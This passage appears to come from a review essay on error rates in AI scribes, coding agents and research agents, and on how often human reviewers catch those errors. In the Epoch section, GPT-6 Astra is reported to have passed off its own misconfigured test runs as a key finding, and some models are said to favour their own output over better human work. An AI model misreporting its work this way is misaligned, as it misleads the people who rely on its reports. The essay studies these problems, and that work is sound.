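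Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists act out clinical interviews while wearing glasses with a camera. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in each note's fields from the video. Across 100 interviews, it got 46 of 2,160 fields wrong (2.1%), with 36 commission errors and ten omissions. Nine of the commission errors were wrong dates of birth, and several others confused one combination drug with another. When other pharmacists reviewed the human-written answers, they changed 11 fields (0.5%), which gives a rough estimate of the human error rate.

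The scribe made 46 errors in 100 histories of about 22 fields each, or errors in about 2% of fields. This rate can't be compared directly with a failure in every third note, because a single error is enough to affect a history. The 46 errors could affect as many as 46 histories, and if they were independent, about 37 histories would contain at least one. Per field, the scribe was no more accurate than Asgari and colleagues' models were per sentence. Fixed fields didn't make errors rare, but they made them easy to define, and the reviewers had few disputes about what counted as an error.

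When Menz and colleagues gave the same model only the sound from the same interviews, the number of wrong fields rose from 46 to 410, of which 358 were omissions. The model got the strength and form of the medicine right 97% of the time with video but only 28% without it, because people seldom read the whole label aloud. The task and the model stayed the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the missing input. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap slightly, as Menz and colleagues had tuned theirs only on video. The interviews were unusually easy, with good light, new labels and every packet on the table.

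### When the interpreter makes the mistake

The audio an AI scribe receives can also be complete but contain errors. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenes in which an English-speaking doctor and a Spanish-speaking patient talk through an interpreter, whose lines included 20 deliberate mistakes. Two scribes were given recordings of the scenes. Eleven of the mistakes affected one scribe's notes, and 12 affected the other's.

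Most of the errors came from mistakes in translating what the patient said. In one scene, the patient says in Spanish that they don't hear well and sometimes have ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentions only the ringing. One AI scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", so the note denied a problem the patient had reported. In another scene, a parent says that a child wheezes at night, and the interpreter leaves this out. One scribe recorded the wheezing anyway, presumably from the parent's Spanish.

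Mistakes in translating the doctor's words were less likely to reach the notes, but one appeared in both scribes' notes. The doctor asks about bright red blood or black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asks only about the blood, and the patient says no. Both notes state that the patient denied having black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter error carried into the note, although it could also be called a hallucination. Without such borderline cases, the totals fall to nine and 11.

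A doctor who spoke no Spanish would probably have written the same thing after asking the question and hearing a "no". The error is harder to catch than most because the note matches both the doctor's memory and the English half of the recording. Only someone who listened to the Spanish half would find out that the patient never heard the question. The study included only 20 scripted mistakes, too few to show how often this happens, but it shows that a scribe can pass such errors on and sometimes correct them.

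### How serious the errors are

Notes with the same number of errors can carry very different risks. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Most errors were mild, such as a wrong statement that a patient could use a computer. But 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One of these notes wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin, which the doctor had never given.

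Other audits give much higher figures. A 2025 study of five scribes, led by Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. Fox and colleagues' models graded 77% of the verified findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect a patient's treatment or safety, but the models had already discarded most of the unimportant errors by that stage. Of the two clinicians who regraded samples, one tended to give higher severity grades than the models and the other lower ones. Estimates of severity seem to depend on the reviewer about as much as estimates of frequency do.

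Reviewers generally rate invented statements as more dangerous than missing ones. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors rated 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, against 84 from hallucinations. Checking those notes only for false statements would have missed about three quarters of the major errors. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians put more hallucinations or misplaced statements (14) than omissions (seven) in the two most serious grades, though they may have forgotten some of what their notes left out.

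In the San Francisco study of discharge summaries, the physicians' errors and the model's were equally harmful on average, at about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. The model made more errors, and its summaries as a whole scored 0.84 for potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'. Both scores are low, but reviewers saw a potential for permanent harm in one of the model's 100 summaries and in none of the physicians'.

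All these ratings describe what could happen if nobody corrected the draft, and none of the studies followed patients to see whether anyone came to harm. Doctors do change or discard many drafts. In one hospital trial described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), they used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, of which doctors left 143 unchanged. Experiments with planted mistakes can test whether doctors catch the dangerous errors when they edit. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that nobody had yet studied scribes' notes after editing. Small and colleagues provide some evidence for hospital summaries. They gave junior doctors ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. After the edits, summaries drafted by the model still contained more invented information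 than those drafted by physicians.

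## Expert review of AI-written code and research

Audits of AI scribes depend on a person or a model reading the notes, because nobody can test a clinical note by running it. A computer can run code and compare the result with the right answer in seconds, and many benchmarks grade coding agents by such tests alone. In several recent studies, experts also read the agents' work and accepted much less of it than had passed the tests.

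### What an automated test checks

A test runs a piece of code on an input that somebody has chosen and compares the result with the expected answer. Suppose a program needs a function that picks the newest version from a list of version numbers, and a coding agent writes this in Python:

```python
def latest(versions):
    return max(versions)
```

The project has tests for the first two rows of this table but not for the third.

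| Versions in the list | Right answer | Function's answer | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 1.9 and 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1.9 and 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.9 | No |

The function passes both tests but is wrong. It receives the version numbers as text, which Python compares one character at a time, so it treats "1.9" as newer than "1.10" because 9 is greater than 1. A program using it would tell people with version 1.9 that they were up to date when 1.10 was already out. The program wouldn't crash, and the mistake would stay hidden until part of a version number reached 10.

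One more test would catch this error, but somebody has to think of the case first. Tests like these also don't check whether other programmers can read the code or whether it follows the project's conventions.

A test can also be too strict. Suppose a third test gave the function an empty list and required the exact message "No versions supplied", which wasn't in the request. A function that compared versions correctly but used different wording would fail.

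### Patches that passed the tests

Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for METR. The patches were for bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark that people had screened for unfair tests, and 265 of them had passed the tests. They came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could accept a patch or ask for changes.

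The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had already merged. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

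The comparison with human patches is unfair to the models in some ways. Programmers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, so the human patches were final versions, while the models had one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68%. But METR helped the models by removing stray debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

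Many of the human patches that maintainers rejected were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to something they would merge. METR therefore also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. The models still scored only about half as high by this standard as they did on the tests.

Not every rejected patch contains a silent error. One rejected only for its quality, for example because it was wordy, may give the right answer every time. But a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug, or that breaks another part of the program, does contain a silent error for a team that relies on the tests. Maintainers would not merge half of the patches, so at most half contained silent errors that they noticed. They may have missed others, because they were reading old versions of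 the projects and couldn't run the usual automatic checks.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures involved only code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

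METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, suggests that visible faults are more common than silent ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems, but only one had a fault in its main function. Four patches are too few to estimate how common each fault is. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a task.

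Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems, especially the stylistic ones, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The main study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the newest model it tested is more than a year old.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A program with a security flaw can do everything its users ask until someone attacks it. For example, a function that checks passwords might accept every correct password and reject every wrong one, but take slightly longer to answer when the username exists. An attacker could use the delay to find out which accounts are real, and tests of correct and wrong passwords would not reveal the flaw.

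Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents leave such flaws. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an agent and barely reviewing what it writes. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers took the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security.

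Each solution then went through two sets of human-written tests, one to check that the feature worked and one to check for the known security flaw. People reviewed all the security tests and rewrote any that would have accepted only the project's own fix.

The best of the 12 combinations of model and agent software was Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent. Its solutions worked in 57% of tasks, but were also secure in only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. In a later presentation, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that naming the kind of weakness to avoid, or having the agent identify it, raised the share of secure solutions by only about 3 percentage points and lowered the share that worked by as much as 7 points.

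A human programmer got every one of these tasks wrong the first time, so the result doesn't mean that four in five features written by AI have a security hole. Because the human baseline is zero by design, the benchmark shows that agents make the same mistakes as people, but not whether they make them more often. It also tests for only one known flaw per task, with an average of 3.5 security tests compared with 67 functional tests, so a solution that passes may have some other flaw.

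Endor Labs, a security company, runs an extended version with 200 tasks that includes commercial coding agents. The table shows four results from its leaderboard, two older ones and two newer ones that Hyrax (2026), a software company, reported in June. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7% | 4.5% | 22% |
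| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, in the coding tool Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

The gap between the rates of working code and secure code grew from 48 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 61 for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 writes working code much more often. The last column is more relevant to someone who deploys whatever passes the ordinary tests, because it covers only working solutions. It has improved, but roughly seven in ten working solutions from the newer models still had the flaw.

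Even this improvement may be partly overstated, because the benchmark uses public projects and a model may have seen the real fix during training. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, found that some agents had recalled the published fix and that others had found traces of it in the files they were given. An agent that remembers a fix gets credit for security it might not achieve in new code. After Endor Labs corrected the scores for several new models, those models still scored far lower on security than on function.

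Other benchmarks show a problem of similar size. In *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent tested wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of tasks. *AutoSUIT Bench* (2026) covers Python, Java and C/C++, and in every language models passed functional tests more often than security tests. The models did well on the most common kinds of security weakness and worse on rarer ones.

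### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a harder replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

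Most of the faults make tasks unfairly hard for the model. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, like the exact wording of the message in the version-number example. Other task descriptions leave out a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess, or point towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining fault is that the tests cover too little of the feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but the agents' review put it at 4.1%. Language models may find missing tests harder to notice than bad ones, much as LLM judges struggle to spot omissions in clinical notes.

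The best model scored 80.3%, even though about 23% of the tasks, by the lower count, had some fault other than thin tests. If correct solutions could never pass those tasks, no model could score above 77%, so models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the project's own code.

METR found little sign of overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 bugs and would have accepted a patch for only one of those bugs. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be almost one in five. OpenAI says it has since found fundamental design flaws in that benchmark too.

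Broken tests make it hard to convert a benchmark score into an error rate. A model that scores 80% may have passed some tasks with wrong solutions and failed others with correct ones.

### Two research papers

Nobody can write a test for a good answer to an open research question, so the only check is an expert's opinion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan drew on for their claim of a "growing chasm". The trial used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's version as conference reviewers would.

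One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credit for running experiments on rented processors.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete typeset papers. The researchers had to step in for only one technical problem, a bug in the agent software. In a survey before the trial, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

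The reviewers still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1. For the tables paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". For the personas paper, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

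Kirgis and colleagues looked through the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result in the papers. Rerunning that code would not have revealed the problems, which were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions the agents drew from them. The reviewers could judge both because they had spent months on the same questions.

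The agents also had AI reviewers. Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, which both agents mentioned in their final reports. It's unclear whether the stricter AI reviewers were good judges, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

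Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders were also co-authors of the study and had answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice tested this by sending papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are not borderline, and both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

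The trial had no human baseline. The original authors had months to work on the questions, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days the agents had. The agents fell short of publishable research, but a capable person with the same deadline might have too.

### Everyday work at a research group

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's regular work. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, as they would a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

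The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment testing other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The 22% was a correct count, so a reader would have had to ask why the runs failed, rather than check the arithmetic, to find the mistake.

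Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The difference was obvious to people reading the work, although the two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents had. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about using the same model as both writer and judge.

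Real employees may not always meet the employee standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted. Without human work graded on the same list, we can't tell how far 82% is from what Epoch's staff usually achieve. In one narrower comparison, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

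Models are getting better at work that experts judge, but the evidence that this is closing the gap with test scores is mixed. In METR's study, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores did, which would mean a widening gap, but the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, far less than the margin of error. The study ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover any change since then.

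The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has newer results for freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. When this benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Part of the rise comes from better agent software, but Claude Opus 4.8 also had improved software and reached only 8.3%, so the model probably made a large difference.

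The top score on Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% within a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Such averages can also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will stay low even as Epoch hands more of its work to them.

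For code, the most direct test of whether the gap is closing would be to repeat METR's blind review with models from 2026 and let them revise their patches in response to the maintainers' comments. If most of the remaining objections are about style, a round of comments should resolve many of them. Silent errors would be harder to fix this way, because maintainers can only comment on faults they notice.

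## Experiments on where people place trust and which errors they catch

METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff were looking for faults in the work they were given. Most people who use AI have another job to do, and they decide as they go which tasks to give it and how closely to read the result. To study how people choose tasks, some researchers ask people who have seen a model answer one question to predict how it will do on another. To study how closely people read, others put errors into AI output and count how many the reader catches.

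### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test an AI system on everything, so people try a few tasks and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use an invented example to show how this can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both might conclude, correctly, that the first model is only good for arithmetic and, wrongly, that the second can do any maths.

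Suppose the user gives the first model 100 arithmetic problems and the second model 100 problems of each kind. The first gets everything right, while the second gets a third of its answers wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question. The second also solves twice as many problems, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to see how people generalise. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

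For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They did not treat one right answer as evidence that the model could do everything, which is roughly what Lee and See call functional specificity. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a 46% chance, according to a statistical model of the responses) than after a right one (32%).

These habits make sense for judging a person, because someone who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. They work less well for language models. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation, which made people more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong. It also worked out which positions some football players had swapped into, then failed on a puzzle with nearly the same wording.

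Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people could predict their successes. They trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate the survey responses and applied it to 500 pairs of questions, instead of asking people about each model. If *b* is the predicted confidence that an answer will be right, a right answer scores *b* and a wrong one scores α(1 − *b*), where α is the weight on mistakes. They divided the total by the highest possible score, so the result lies between 0 and 1. α is 1 for someone who would use a model only when at least 50% confident, and 99 for someone who requires 99% confidence.

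| Model | Used at 50% confidence | Used at 90% | Used at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models where they shouldn't.

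The numbers support a weaker claim, that people would have been too confident about both GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much less capable model. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about those answers. That was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, and a difference of about one percentage point across 500 pairs could be chance. The score measures doubt per wrong answer, so GPT-4 gets no credit for giving fewer of them. The stronger result is that people generalise in predictable ways that don't match where these models fail.

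Respondents also saw only one answer before revising their estimate, while a regular user has seen hundreds. More experience should improve a user's estimate, but only if the user finds out which answers were wrong.

### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied whether models fail where people expect them to. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on sums, anagrams, science and geography questions, and tasks such as rearranging a conference agenda. They measured difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail.

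The models did worse on harder items, but they also failed on easy ones. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, and it was nearly error-free only on easy and medium science questions. Someone who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers will probably trust it to add 3,913 and 92, but the model may get that sum wrong. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer much less often than earlier models, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had not answered.

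In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. The only exceptions were easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where they rarely accepted wrong answers. Both are quick to check. Anyone can compare the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word, but they would need a map and population figures to check the largest city within 98 km of Altea. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

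The findings about the models are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested no models that reason at length before answering, and such models no longer fail at simple addition. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated where a geneticist might expect them, in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that was still changing. On the hardest questions, different models often gave the same wrong answer, so a user who checked with a second model could have become more confident in a mistake.

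Newer models can still mislead someone who tries them once. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessments, running each three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. A teacher who saw only a successful run would have had no reason to doubt the model. Neither of these 2026 studies measured what people expected of the models, so they update the findings about errors but not those about trust.

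### Relying on AI too much or too little

In *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants GPT-4 and had others work without it. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it did better work. On a task chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, they were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without it. This shows that people followed GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities, but not that they did so because of its earlier successes. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and might be able to do the same task.

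People can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by accepting more of its answers, provided they knew which ones to accept. The trial didn't test why access didn't help more, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression or asked GPT-4 the wrong questions.

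### Faulty replies to patients

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of whether doctors catch errors in AI-written text in 2025. Twenty primary-care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

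- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would correct four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

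Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited each draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have counted those replies as checked.

The study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies without AI drafts. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot anyway, so the results show how many errors got through but not how many the drafts caused.

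*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is evidence against the idea that people are especially bad at noticing what is missing. However, *For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

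Four errors are too few to settle this, and the omissions in Biro's study were unusual. A physician who read the patient's message could see the warning signs on the screen and only had to notice that the reply ignored them. A doctor checking a scribe's note for a missing allergy usually has only the note and their memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects other results that suggest the same thing. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports and found between 42% and 92% of them. A missing word is easier to spot than a missing fact because it often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense.

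### Wrong suggestions about scans

Radiologists have taken part in more of these experiments than other doctors. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

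| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the drop exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. Readings without suggestions would have given a fairer comparison. Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell whether those made them more trusting.

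In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with the false marking. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

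Experience fully protected readers in the aneurysm study but only partly in the BI-RADS study. Each group in the aneurysm study contributed only 30 readings of this kind with AI and 30 without, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. The tasks also differed. An expert can look at the marked spot and see that it is a normal branching vessel, but a BI-RADS category sums up a whole image and gives the reader nothing specific to inspect.

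Readers also respond to what the AI leaves unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI's markings and 39% with them. They seem to have taken a missing marking as a sign that nothing was there. Similarly, if a clinical note doesn't mention an allergy, a doctor could assume the patient has none.

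*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compares a more structured judgement with a more open-ended one on the same cases. Trainee radiologists saw an AI risk estimate while they assigned a BI-RADS category and then decided what should happen to the patient. Wrong estimates clearly reduced the accuracy of their decisions about patients but had no statistically significant effect on their categories. When trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate on what to do next in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but made the right decision in only 4.3% of evaluations. Formal criteria for each category may have helped the trainees hold to their own view. All the participants were trainees, though, and experienced radiologists might hold to their own view as firmly on treatment as on categories.

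### Warnings, training and code

Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked on six written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions that half the physicians saw for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

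Wrong AI advice may mislead doctors partly for reasons unrelated to AI. When researchers told physicians that the same wrong advice came from either an AI system or a human expert, accuracy fell by a similar amount. A junior doctor who defers to a consultant's mistaken diagnosis makes the same kind of error. However, an AI scribe or image reader gives advice on every case, so the same doctor may encounter its mistakes every day.

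In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related tasks to two groups of programmers, only one of which had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI coding model, so its error rate is out of date. The finding about false confidence is more likely to apply to today's tools, since most working solutions in the SusVibes tests still contained a security flaw.

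### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task like baggage screening. Volunteers missed a far larger share of the targets when few of the images contained one than when half did. A person who has found nothing in a long run of images tends to stop searching each image sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting something.

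The effect could also work in the other direction. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) notes that if AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists who read the high-risk list will see more cancers than usual and may change their threshold without realising it.

Suppose two AI scribes each write 1,000 notes. Errors are so rare in the better scribe's notes that its reviewer catches half as large a share of them as the other scribe's reviewer does.

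| | Poor scribe | Good scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 300 | 20 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 70% | 35% |
| Errors caught | 210 | 7 |
| Errors left in | 90 | 13 |
| Notes read per error caught | about 5 | about 143 |

Patients are much better off with the good scribe, even though its reviewer is less alert. But the review achieves little, and the reviewer reads about 143 notes for each error they find. A reviewer who catches seven errors in 1,000 notes might also put the scribe's error rate at 0.7%, when it is really 2%. Every missed error makes the scribe look more reliable than it is, which gives the reviewer a reason to read the next note less carefully.

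The larger danger comes when the system gets worse. If a software update raised the number of faulty notes from 20 to 100, a reviewer who still caught 35% would miss 65, while one who caught 70% would miss 30. A reviewer would probably become more alert after finding several errors, but how soon depends on how many they find.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) makes the same argument about real scribes: "A scribe that was wrong half the time would keep you sharp." Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that the physicians in their study became less attentive because most of the drafts were fine. They didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, so they couldn't test this. To test it directly, researchers could give several groups of physicians the same faulty drafts mixed with different numbers of good ones.

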